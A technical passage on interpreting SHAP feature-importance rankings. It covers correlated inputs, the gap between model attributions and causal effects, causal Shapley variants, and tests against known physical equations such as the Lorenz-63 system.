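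Because Shapley values are additive, averaging signed SHAP values across regressors gives the exact SHAP values of a combined regressor that averages their predictions, provided that all the models use the same background data. An analyst who deploys this combined regressor gets a steadier ranking that also describes the model in use.

### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

Another response is to give correlated features one joint score. In the regressors $f_k$, the signed SHAP values of $a$ and $b$ add up to $a+k(a-b)$ in every row. The joint score is 0.80 for every $k$ between 0 and −1, and 0.81 for $k=1$ or $k=-2$. Adding the separate scores of $a$ and $b$ instead would give 2.39 for both $k=1$ and $k=-2$.

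For a neural network, it can be better to switch the group's columns together from the start, as with the columns that encode a category. Composite rows then never contain conflicting values for near-duplicate inputs. If the SHAP values are instead computed separately and added, rows with such conflicts still influence the total.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total, which they call stable in their proposed standard text. They did not measure its stability, and they note elsewhere in the paper that a group's share of the prediction varies between models. The total is stable for $f_k$ because no input outside the group could replace $a$ or $b$. If a third input outside the group had a correlation of 0.7 with both, retraining could also move credit into or out of the group.

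Choosing that boundary takes some judgment. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with a correlation above 0.5. In the Lending Club data, this would merge age with length of credit history and hide a stable order. Karamov and Karamov also interpret their SHAP values by groups of related inputs, which suits measurements that all come from the same indentation curve.

A joint score does not rank the inputs within the group. An engineer who has to remove one of two thermometers would learn how much the model relies on the pair, but not which one to keep.

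## Reading a ranking as causal

Even a perfectly stable ranking describes a model, while most people who make one want to know about the world. An engineer who sees coolant flow at the top of a ranking for reactor cooling will probably think of changing the flow. Going from "this input ranks first" to "changing this input would change the outcome most" takes four premises:

- The ranking describes the model correctly.
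- The model has learned the true statistical relation, so its prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs.
- That relation equals the effect of intervening. Cases in which someone sets an input to a value have the same average outcome as cases in which the input happened to have that value.
- The changes that the ranking compares are about the size of the changes someone could make.

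A SHAP ranking may not describe the model accurately if the SHAP values contain estimation error or rely on off-support points. The model itself may not have learned the true relation if it overfit or had too little data. More data and computation help with both problems, but they don't make a statistical relation causal, because that depends on how the data were generated.

### Accurate models that mislead

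In each of the following cases, the regressor is the best possible predictor and its SHAP values are exact.

Suppose the opening $a$ of a valve affects the coolant flow $b$, which affects the cooling $y$ of a reactor. Both $a$ and $b$ are standard normal, with $b=0.8a+0.6e$, where $e$ is independent noise. The cooling is $y=b+0.3c$ plus noise, where $c$ is an unrelated standard normal input. The flow is a *mediator*, a variable through which the valve affects the outcome. Once we know the flow, the valve adds no information about the cooling, so the best regressor is $f=b+0.3c$. Marginal SHAP gives scores of 0.80 to $b$, 0.24 to $c$ and 0 to $a$. Yet opening the valve by one standard deviation raises the cooling by 0.8 on average, while the same change in $c$ raises it by only 0.3.

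The SHAP value can also have the wrong sign. If opening the valve also had a direct effect of −0.3, so that $y=b-0.3a$, the SHAP value of $a$ would be $-0.3a$, but opening the valve by one unit would still raise $y$ by 0.5.

Leaving the flow out of the original table solves the problem. The best regressor becomes $0.8a+0.3c$, and the valve ranks first with 0.64. But leaving out a *confounder*, a common cause of an input and the outcome, does harm.

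Suppose a fall in air pressure, $z$, strengthens the wind, but the table has no column for pressure. It has a barometer reading, $a$, which equals $z$ plus an instrument error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another input, $c$. The wind is $y=z+0.5c$ plus noise, where $z$ and $c$ are independent and standard normal. The best regressor is $f=0.8a+0.5c$, so the barometer ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.71 against 0.40 for $c$, even though changing the barometer reading would not change the wind. More rows would not change the ranking, and conditional SHAP gives the same scores because $a$ and $c$ are independent.

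An input can even rank high without being associated with the outcome at all. Suppose a model predicts a signal $y$ from a sensor reading $a=y+b$ and the disturbance $b$, where $y$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with unit variance. The model $f=a-b$ recovers the signal exactly. Marginal SHAP gives $a$ a score of 1.13 and $b$ a score of 0.80, so $b$ has 41 percent of the total importance, although the model uses it only to remove the disturbance from the reading. Conditional SHAP lowers its share to 31 percent. The sensor reading has no effect on $y$ either, because the signal causes the reading, so all the importance goes to inputs that can't change the outcome.

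Statisticians call an input like $b$ a *suppressor*. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example, which is a classification problem. A patient's blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for the 15 percent of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 120 implies a 99 percent probability of diabetes if the patient ate no carbohydrate, but less than 1 percent after an average breakfast of $C=60$. Breakfast explains the high reading, so high values of $C$ get negative Shapley values. Someone who took this as an effect would conclude that one large breakfast protects against diabetes.

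Glucose is a *collider* here, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become associated once we know their common effect.

### Setting a model's input

The name "interventional" for marginal SHAP can suggest that it avoids these problems. Janzing and colleagues, who gave the causal argument for it, were careful about what the argument covers. They write

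$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $do(X_S=x_S)$ means that someone sets these inputs from outside instead of observing them. In this equation, $Y$ is the output of the algorithm, and a footnote in their paper states that it is not a property of the external world. If we change the barometer column from 1 to 2, the forecast does rise by 0.8. The equation is correct for the forecast, but it doesn't apply to the wind.

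They also point out that the predicted attribute may be a cause of the features, as with the signal and the sensor. They don't claim that marginal SHAP describes how the measured quantities affect one another.

The two kinds of intervention agree under some conditions. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) note in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* that marginal SHAP matches their causal measure of a model's output if the features don't affect one another. The match extends to the real outcome only if, in addition, the regressor has learned the true relation, no hidden factor affects both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't affect any feature.

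A designed experiment can meet these conditions by setting every input independently at random, so that no input responds to another input, a hidden factor or the outcome. Records from normal operation seldom meet them, because operators and controllers adjust one setting in response to others.

### The size of the change

Even in data from such an experiment, mean absolute SHAP still depends on how much each input varied. Suppose yield rises by 1 for each bar of pressure and by 3 for each degree of temperature, and the standard deviations in the data are 4 bar and 0.5 degrees. If both inputs are normally distributed, pressure ranks first, with a score of 3.2 against 1.2 for temperature. Yet raising temperature by 2 degrees would add 6 to the yield, while raising pressure by 2 bar would add only 2.

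However, two degrees is four standard deviations of the recorded temperature, so the training data contain almost no rows that warm. The larger the change, the less reason there is to trust the model's prediction of its effect. For a decision, it makes more sense to predict the result of each feasible change separately and check whether the data cover that change.

### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

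Several variants of SHAP build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but change the weights of the orders in which features are revealed. With $w(\pi)$ as the weight of order $\pi$, a feature's share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-v(S_\pi^i)\bigr],$$

where $S_\pi^i$ is the set of features that come before $i$. Orders in which every known cause precedes its effects get equal weight, and all other orders get none. In the valve example, $a$ must come before $b$. Revealing $a$ adds $0.8a$ and revealing $b$ adds the remaining $b-0.8a$, so the valve scores 0.64 and the flow 0.48.

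This method works with very incomplete causal knowledge, but it gives up Shapley's symmetry property. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a cause never gets credit for interacting with its effects, because it always comes before them.

Frye and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that classified people's incomes from 12 census features. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. They measured each feature's share of the model's accuracy, not its mean absolute SHAP value. Sex's share rose from a relatively small value to the largest, about 3 percent. This shows how much a little causal knowledge can change a ranking, but there was no known correct ranking to compare the result with.

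Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Causal Shapley values model an intervention on the features in the world, so the absent features can respond. Setting the valve changes the flow, but not vice versa. Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part comes from changing the feature's own value while the distribution of the absent features stays the same, and the indirect part comes from the change in that distribution caused by the intervention. Marginal SHAP includes only direct effects, so the valve's value is zero. Its causal Shapley value is $0.4a$, all of it indirect.

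Their main comparison uses a linear model that depends only on $x_2$, which is correlated with $x_1$. They work out the shares for four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features:

| Why the features are correlated | Causal Shapley value of $x_1$ | Conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | half the indirect effect | the same half |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | the same half |
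| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | the same half |
| Each affects the other | half the indirect effect | the same half |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the four cases because the data are the same in each. To compute causal Shapley values, an analyst needs at least a partial causal order. For features without a known order, the analyst must also judge whether their correlation comes from a hidden factor or from mutual influence.

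Causal Shapley values still explain the prediction, not the outcome. Setting the barometer changes the forecast, so the barometer keeps its score of 0.71.

### do-Shapley

Jung and colleagues replace the prediction with the outcome itself:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Setting the barometer doesn't change the wind, so the barometer's do-Shapley value is 0. Do-Shapley values are provably the only ones that satisfy four axioms. For example, an input that never affects the outcome must get zero, and inputs with the same causal effects must get equal shares. Unlike Shapley's theorem, this uniqueness result also determines the value function. However, the axioms already refer to the effects of interventions, so the result supports do-Shapley only for someone who has decided to measure those effects.

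The method requires a full causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and a mark wherever hidden common causes may exist. It also requires that the effect of setting the variables in every coalition can be computed from observational data. Jung and colleagues prove that this is possible if no chain of hidden common causes links a variable to one of its direct effects. If the barometer might affect the wind and also share a hidden cause with it, observational data alone generally couldn't separate the barometer's effect from the hidden cause's. The paper's simulations of three estimators agreed with the theory.

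A table with $n$ features can require a separate formula for each of $2^n$ coalitions. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) instead train one model of the whole causal system, with a learned function for each variable, and use it to simulate every intervention. Their example is a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Marginal SHAP leaves out the effect of education on seniority. Conditional SHAP includes it but also changes the distribution of age, even though education does not affect age. The simulation sets education, updates seniority accordingly and leaves age unchanged.

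If the trained causal model follows the correct graph and reproduces the distribution of the data, it gives the right answer for any effect that the graph and data determine, even if its functions differ from the true ones. Training the model cannot correct a wrong graph.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn the graph from the data. They use the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if statistical tests find them independent given some of the others, and then directs as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link. The value function is the same as for causal Shapley values, with absent features drawn from linear regressions on their causes. The method then multiplies each feature's share by

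$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|},$$

where $W_i$ is its estimated total effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction's distance from the average. The user doesn't have to supply a graph, but must assume that there are no hidden common causes.

In one synthetic regression task, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95 and Causal SHAP gave it 0. The values for smoking and stress were 5.35 and 0.26, close to the 5.22 and 0.25 that ordinary SHAP gave when Ng and colleagues left coffee out of the table.

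The weighting is flawed even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Take $f=2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent causes with mean zero and effects of 2 and 1. At $(1,1)$, the obvious shares are 2 and 1, but Causal SHAP gives 2.4 and 0.6 because it counts the effect sizes twice. At $(1,-4)$, the weighted shares are 4/3 and −4/3, which sum to zero, so the rescaling divides by zero.

Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance on two medical classification datasets and measured how well a random forest predicted. On the irritable bowel syndrome data, the area under the ROC curve was 0.859 with Causal SHAP's ranking and 0.855 with KernelSHAP's, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. The difference is too small to favour either method. Features that predict well also score well on this test, whether or not they are causes.

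### cc-Shapley

To deal with suppressors, Martin and Haufe treat the feature under study differently from the features that serve as its context. They only observe the feature but set its context by intervention:

$$I_S(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr].$$

The cc-Shapley value averages this difference over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights. In the sensor example, setting $a$ cuts its link to the disturbance, so $b$ adds nothing in any context and scores 0. The shares no longer have to add up to the prediction's distance from the average.

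Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and examined how one feature's coefficient changed when they added another feature as context. When the added feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. They estimated the causal graph with an algorithm that can recover it from linear systems with non-normal noise, like these. In a synthetic diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley values reversed this.

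Another experiment used measured protein concentrations. For the protein PKC, ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, matching PKC's association with the target on its own. That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the cc-Shapley values are correct. The method needs a known causal graph without hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every feature and context.

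A high cc-Shapley value doesn't imply that the input affects the outcome. Glucose rightly gets credit as a sign of diabetes, but lowering a glucose reading would not remove the disease.

### The variants compared

The valve, barometer and sensor examples are simple enough that we can calculate their scores exactly. Causal SHAP is not in the table because its scores depend on the graph the algorithm finds.

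| Method | Valve (has an effect) | Barometer (no effect) | Disturbance (no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| do-Shapley | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0 |

The hidden air pressure violates the assumptions of cc-Shapley, but recording it would only halve the barometer's score.

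Only do-Shapley gives a positive score to the valve and zero to the other two inputs. Parafita and colleagues prove that any input without a causal path to the outcome gets zero, so those zeros come from the graph. The analyst must therefore already know that the barometer doesn't affect the wind.

Even do-Shapley doesn't rank inputs by the size of their effects. It gives the valve 0.32 and the flow 0.58. Setting each to its recorded values in turn would change cooling by an average of 0.64 for the valve and 0.80 for the flow. These effects overlap because the valve works through the flow, but Shapley shares must add up to a fixed total, so they divide the overlap. If we also require causes to be added before their effects, the shares become 0.64 and 0.48 and the ranking reverses, although the graph and the data are the same.

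Sun and colleagues make the same distinction between attributing a prediction and estimating an effect. In their example, one person has a body mass index of 30 and sleeps five hours, and another has an index of 25 and sleeps seven. The first person's predicted risk of a heart attack is 11 percentage points higher. On average, each unit of body mass index adds 1 point and each lost hour of sleep adds 2, which accounts for 9 points. The other 2 come from the combination of high index and short sleep. If the averages hold for the first person, Shapley's rule gives 6 points to body mass index and 5 to sleep. But reducing that person's index to 25 without changing their sleep would lower the risk by 7 points, not 6. Someone who knows the causal graph can calculate the effect of a planned change without dividing it into shares.

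### What a score of zero implies

People also read the bottom of a ranking causally, as a list of inputs that are safe to ignore. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant" and work out when one implies another. An input may have no association with the outcome, add no information once we know the other inputs, not appear in the prediction function, or have no effect when someone changes it.

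In one of their examples, as with the valve, an input adds no information but still has an effect. So an input can have an effect even if its marginal SHAP score is zero or a model predicts just as well without it.

Raskutti and colleagues also compared importance measures on simulated data with 18 inputs, 12 of which were pure noise. They computed nearly all the measures on the true function instead of a trained model, which removes training error. One simulation had two chains of three inputs, with only the last input of each chain in the function. The earlier inputs cause the outcome but add no predictive information once the last one is known. SAGE, the measure based on prediction error, still gave them credit, because some coalitions lack the later inputs. This is a mistake only if the ranking is meant to show which inputs the full model needs, rather than which have an effect. In another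 simulation, with hidden common causes, six inputs were relevant in every predictive sense but none had an effect. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP, but marginal SHAP would give the earlier inputs in the chains exactly zero.

An input's causal Shapley value is zero if setting the input never changes the average prediction, whatever other inputs are also set. But a value of zero doesn't prove that the input has no such effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for one row of the small regression tree with two binary inputs. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that this is common. Cancellation in every row is much harder to produce than cancellation in one, so a mean absolute score of zero is stronger evidence of no effect than a zero for a single row.

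A zero implies no effect only when it comes from a randomized experiment. If someone assigns an input's values at random, the input is independent of the outcome exactly when changing it leaves the distribution of outcomes the same. This holds only for values that the experiment includes, and only for changes to that input alone, averaged over everything else. For example, if $y=ab$ and both inputs are −1 or 1 at random, $y$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever the value of $a$, yet changing $a$ alone always reverses the sign of $y$.

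Without randomization, an input with a large effect on the output can show no association with it in the data. Suppose a thermostat adjusts a heater so well that the indoor temperature never changes. A regressor trained on the records would predict the same temperature in every row. Every marginal and conditional SHAP value would then be zero, even though switching off the heater would make the house cold.

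## Physical significance and tests against known equations

In the natural sciences, people usually compute a SHAP ranking to learn about something other than the model. Higgs and colleagues review regression studies in Earth science that use SHAP to choose inputs for a forecast, to judge whether a network has learned sensible physics, or to propose new mechanisms.

### Vertical fluxes over the Gulf Stream

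Many global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide, so they miss smaller motions, such as those along weather fronts, that carry heat, moisture and momentum up and down. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler, 2026) trains a neural network to predict these vertical fluxes from the coarse state of each column. The training data came from a 30-year simulation with a 14-kilometre grid over the North Atlantic, fine enough to resolve the fronts.

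The network has 244 inputs: eleven variables at 22 heights, plus surface pressure and a measure of the energy available for convection. Its 88 outputs are four fluxes at the same 22 heights. It explains 50 to 80 percent of the variance in each flux at the heights where that flux matters most.

Ismaili and colleagues used DeepExplainer with 2,000 background rows to explain ten random batches of 1,000 rows each. Each output needs its own SHAP values, so one batch takes about 176 million backward passes. To rank the variables, they summed the mean absolute SHAP values over all heights of a variable and all heights of the four fluxes.

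Ismaili and colleagues also used the signs of the SHAP values. Upward moisture fluxes were associated with cold air near the surface, warm air at the top of the boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere) and northerly wind near the ground. They interpret this as cold air flowing out over a warm ocean and forcing moist air to rise. They suggest that such outbreaks matter for slantwise convection, in which air rises along a tilted path. They add that SHAP shows correlations, which need not be causal.

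In ablation experiments, the researchers also retrained the network with different sets of inputs and compared the accuracy. Adding vertical velocity as the last input improved the score by about 20 percent for every flux. Adding horizontal differences in wind and temperature between neighbouring columns also helped. However, vertical velocity ranked fairly low by SHAP, and the horizontal differences ranked extremely low.

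Ablation measures how much accuracy a network can gain from an input when it is retrained, while SHAP measures how far the input moves the predictions of a single trained network. In the ablation experiments, the horizontal wind differences helped networks that had no access to vertical velocity. The network explained with SHAP has both inputs, which overlap because air that converges near the surface has to rise. Ismaili and colleagues speculate that this network relies on vertical velocity and moisture instead of the wind differences.

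One proposed explanation for vertical velocity's ranking is that it matters most in organized heavy precipitation, which makes up about 0.3 percent of the rows but has by far the largest fluxes. If the fluxes there are 20 times as large as in the other rows, those rows supply 6 percent of the average absolute flux but 55 percent of the average squared flux. Accuracy scores based on squared errors therefore depend heavily on rows that have little effect on mean absolute SHAP.

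The ranking also depends on how the researchers added up the scores. Summing across columns favors a variable with 22 columns over surface pressure, which has one. Temperature near the surface and temperature higher up push the moisture flux in opposite directions, and a sum of absolute values counts both in full. The total also depends on the constants that the researchers chose to put the four fluxes on a similar scale. The ten batches test the effect of choosing different rows, but all use the same trained network, so they don't measure variation from retraining.

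Ismaili and colleagues suspected that vertical velocity carried too much information because including it produced a large gain in the ablation experiments. The strongest upward motion in the training data was more than twice as fast as in a simulation on a coarse grid. Averaging a fine simulation had left traces of small-scale motion in the input that a real coarse model would not supply. They recommend leaving vertical velocity out.

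### Strength of an effect and range of an input

As the yield example with pressure and temperature showed, a SHAP score combines the strength of an effect with how much the input varied. A change in that variation can reverse the ranking even if the network has learned the physical law perfectly. Take the law

$$f=10a+b,$$

where $a$ is the temperature of the coolant entering a machine and $b$ is the outdoor temperature, both in degrees. A controller holds $a$ steady, with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, while $b$ has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If both are normally distributed and the background covers the same period, the scores are $0.798\times10\times0.05=0.40$ for $a$ and $0.80$ for $b$. The outdoor temperature ranks first, although a degree of coolant temperature has ten times the effect.

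| Standard deviation of $a$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

A second plant that obeys the same law but has a looser controller would produce the opposite ranking, so two laboratories can publish contradictory lists of "drivers" while agreeing on the physics.

To measure the strength of an effect, an analyst can instead average the absolute derivative of the network, which here gives 10 and 1. This comparison works only if the inputs are in comparable units, and it describes only small changes. The network must also have learned the slope for $a$ from very little variation. If the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, a least-squares fit to 400 rows gives a standard error of 0.05 for the coefficient of $b$ and 1 for that of $a$.

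In real data, it can be hard to separate the strength of an input's effect from the range of its values. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP to explain a boosted-tree regressor that predicts the output of a solar plant in Porto a day ahead. The forecast amount of low cloud had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.45 kilowatts in winter, level with the third most important input, but only 0.26 in summer, when it ranked fifth. The scores alone don't show whether low cloud varies more in winter or the same amount of cloud changes the prediction more.

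### Benchmarks with known contributions

To find out whether an explanation is physically right, one needs a case where the right answer is known. Mamalakis and colleagues built such a case for regression in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021). They generated a synthetic climate problem from an additively separable function,

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_n(x_n),$$

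in which the contribution of each input is simply its own term. They then trained a fully connected network on the generated data and compared several explanation methods with the known contributions.

For an additive function, the exact SHAP value of input $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$ minus the background average of $C_i$. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of SHAP, but it leaves out interactions, which are the hard part of dividing up a prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients (the gradient explainer with a single reference row) also agree exactly on additive functions if they use the same reference.

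A second difficulty is that the trained network only approximates the known function, so a wrong explanation could come from either the explanation method or the network. High accuracy makes the network a less likely cause but does not rule it out. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) acknowledges this problem for a similar benchmark with an image classifier.

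### The Lorenz-63 test

Higgs and colleagues took a system with interactions and known equations. The three variables of the Lorenz-63 convection model change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z,$$

with $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$. Its states settle onto a butterfly-shaped set, the attractor. A state circles within one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crosses to the other. Small errors grow slowly within a lobe and quickly in the corridor between the two.

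They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. Its $R^2$ on held-out data was 0.9999. They then applied seven explanation methods, including exact Shapley values, which require only eight coalitions when there are three inputs. They set absent inputs to their mean values.

The physical references come from the equations alone. If we nudge the initial state by a small amount $\delta$, the nudge evolves according to

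$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix}\delta.$$

Following this for 0.25 time units gives the derivative of each forecast variable with respect to each initial variable. Weather forecasters call this the tangent-linear model. Write $u=(x,y,z)$ for the initial state, $\bar u$ for the mean state and $J_i(u)$ for the derivative of one forecast variable with respect to input $i$. Higgs and colleagues built three references from it:

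| Reference | Value for input $i$ | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | $J_i(u)$ | The network's gradient |
| State-weighted | $u_i\,J_i(u)$ | Input × gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Path-integrated | $(u_i-\bar u_i)\int_0^1 J_i(\bar u+\alpha(u-\bar u))\,d\alpha$ | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction backwards through the network, dividing it at each neuron in proportion to what the inputs contributed.

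Each reference suits only one family of methods because the three formulas measure different things. For the law $f=10a+b$ at the point $(1,3)$, with a mean state of $(1,1)$, the derivatives are 10 and 1, the state-weighted values are 10 and 3, and the path-integrated values are 0 and 2. All three pairs are correct. Exact SHAP values for a network that reproduced the law perfectly would be 0 and 2, which rank $b$ first, and that ranking would look wrong if we compared it with the derivatives.

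The path-integrated reference isn't a perfect match for SHAP either. It is the Aumann–Shapley value of the true equations, which can differ from the Shapley value when inputs interact, as they do in the Lorenz equations through the products $xz$ and $xy$. A closer reference would be the Shapley values of the true equations, which can be computed by evaluating the equations only eight times per state, once for each combination of actual and mean values.

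### How well the values agreed

Higgs and colleagues compared the methods with the references at 500 states on the attractor. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives 4,500 values per method. They used four measures:

- *Sign agreement* is the share of values with the same sign as the reference, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values.
- *Dominant-variable accuracy* is how often the method and the reference agree on the most influential input for an output. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
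- *Rank correlation* compares the order of the three inputs, for each state and output, and averages the results.
- *Magnitude correlation* compares the absolute values across all states, inputs and outputs together.

Each family of methods scored highest against its own reference. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Matching reference | Another family's reference |
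|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

For matching references, the upper end of each range is close to perfect. The magnitude figures for these references exclude one variant of relevance propagation, which discards negative contributions and behaved differently from the other variants.

The two measures of order can disagree, which matters to anyone who reads only the top of a ranking. With three inputs, swapping either the first and second or the second and third gives a rank correlation of 0.5, but only the first swap gets the leading input wrong. Higgs and colleagues note that a method can recover the order well on average and still identify the leading input inconsistently when the top two are close.

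All these comparisons are between values for single states, so they don't directly test a ranking by mean absolute SHAP. That ranking averages over the attractor and could be right even if many individual values were wrong. The averaged scores for $y$ are well above those for $x$ and $z$. Most of the difference comes from the effect of $y$ on the forecast of $z$, which can't be seen in a single total over the three outputs.

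Taking absolute values also makes the methods look more alike. When Higgs and colleagues kept the signs, correlations between the network's gradients and the state-weighted methods were between −0.08 and 0.02, but the correlations rose to as much as 0.35 when they took absolute values.

The choice of reference state also mattered here. When Higgs and colleagues moved the baseline for integrated gradients from the mean to the far edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. When the SHAP background consisted of real states close to each explained state, the SHAP map resembled the gradient map.

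### Forecast skill and physical agreement

Higgs and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more accurate where forecasts were less accurate. For each state, they measured the angle between a method's values and the physical reference, and how unevenly the equations stretch small errors. The stretching is most uneven in the corridor between the lobes. As it became more uneven, six of the seven methods agreed better with the matching reference, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.80 in magnitude. Forecast errors also grew, though this relation was weaker, with a correlation of 0.23.

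Their explanation is that errors grow slowly within a lobe, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. In the corridor, wrong sensitivities soon lead to a bad forecast, so training corrects them. For gradients, part of the pattern may come from measuring error as an angle, because sensitivities are weak in the lobes and a given absolute error changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

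A one-input example shows how accuracy and sensitivity can part. Let the true law be $f=a$, with $a$ standard normal, and let the network have learned

$$\hat f=a+0.01\sin(100a).$$

The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.01, and its $R^2$ is 0.99995. But the true slope is always 1, and the model's slope is $1+\cos(100a)$, which varies between 0 and 2.

SHAP values are less fragile in this respect because they depend on differences between predictions rather than on slopes. Suppose the network is within $\varepsilon$ of the true law at every composite row used in the calculation. Then each entry of the value function is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and each difference between two entries by at most $2\varepsilon$. Because the Shapley weights sum to 1, each SHAP value and each mean absolute SHAP score is also off by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.02 in the example.

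The network has to be accurate at composite rows as well as real ones. In the Lorenz test, a composite state combines current values of some variables with mean values of others, and most such states lie off the attractor. The $R^2$ of 0.9999 was measured on the attractor, so it doesn't measure accuracy at those states. A scientist who has the governing equations can check that accuracy by running the equations from a sample of composite states and comparing the results with the network's predictions.

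Few real systems can be tested this completely, but physical models can supply approximate sensitivities for weather. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons, both using gradients rather than SHAP values. Baño-Medina and colleagues found that a neural weather model and a physical model agreed closely on which narrow band of moisture intensified the storm Xynthia. Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast, another neural weather model, overestimated sensitivity to moisture tenfold and lacked the upstream structure expected from physics.

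### Agreement with expert expectation

Where no reference exists, researchers usually ask whether the ranking makes physical sense. Haslauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves*, did this for networks predicting how much momentum atmospheric waves carry upwards from mountains. The 153 inputs describe the terrain, and the wind and temperature at 37 heights. SHAP ranked the terrain and the east–west wind highest. For the east–west momentum flux at a given height, the east–west wind at that height mattered most, and the wind just below it also mattered. This agrees with theory, because the waves travel mainly upwards.

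That pattern is specific enough to be some evidence that the network learned physical relationships, because a network that had learned nonsense would be unlikely to show it. But the target is defined as a product of horizontal wind and vertical motion at the same height, so part of the pattern may follow from that definition. The test is weaker for winds above the chosen height, which also scored well. Haslauer and colleagues suggest that changes of wind with height or secondary waves could be responsible, but allow that the network may have learned correlations that aren't causal. The two leading terrain inputs, roughness and slope, have a correlation of 0.98, so their order means little.

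The Gulf Stream study contains a similar case. The network linked upward moisture fluxes to a *more* stable temperature profile, the opposite of what Ismaili and colleagues expected. They suggest that stability may suppress ordinary upright convection and allow slantwise convection instead. This may well be true, but the opposite sign would have matched their expectation, so neither result would have counted against the network.

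How strongly expert agreement supports a ranking depends almost entirely on how often experts would reject a wrong one, which researchers rarely measure. Suppose half of all networks in some field have learned the right physics, and experts find 90 percent of the rankings from those networks plausible. If experts also accept 60 percent of the rankings from the other networks, the probability that a plausible ranking comes from a network that has learned the right physics is $0.9/(0.9+0.6)$, or 60 percent, only slightly above the initial 50 percent. If they accept only 10 percent of the rankings from the other networks, the probability is 90 percent.

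The solar study suggests that the rejection rate can be low. With all 21 inputs, the second most important was clear-sky irradiance, the sunlight that would arrive without clouds. Khan and colleagues then removed it and three other inputs that largely duplicated the rest. The error rose only from 11.79 to 11.85 percent of the plant's capacity, but the height of the sun moved from a low rank to second place, and its score rose from 0.12 to 0.76 kilowatts. An expert would accept either ranking, since both inputs indicate how much sunlight is possible at that hour.

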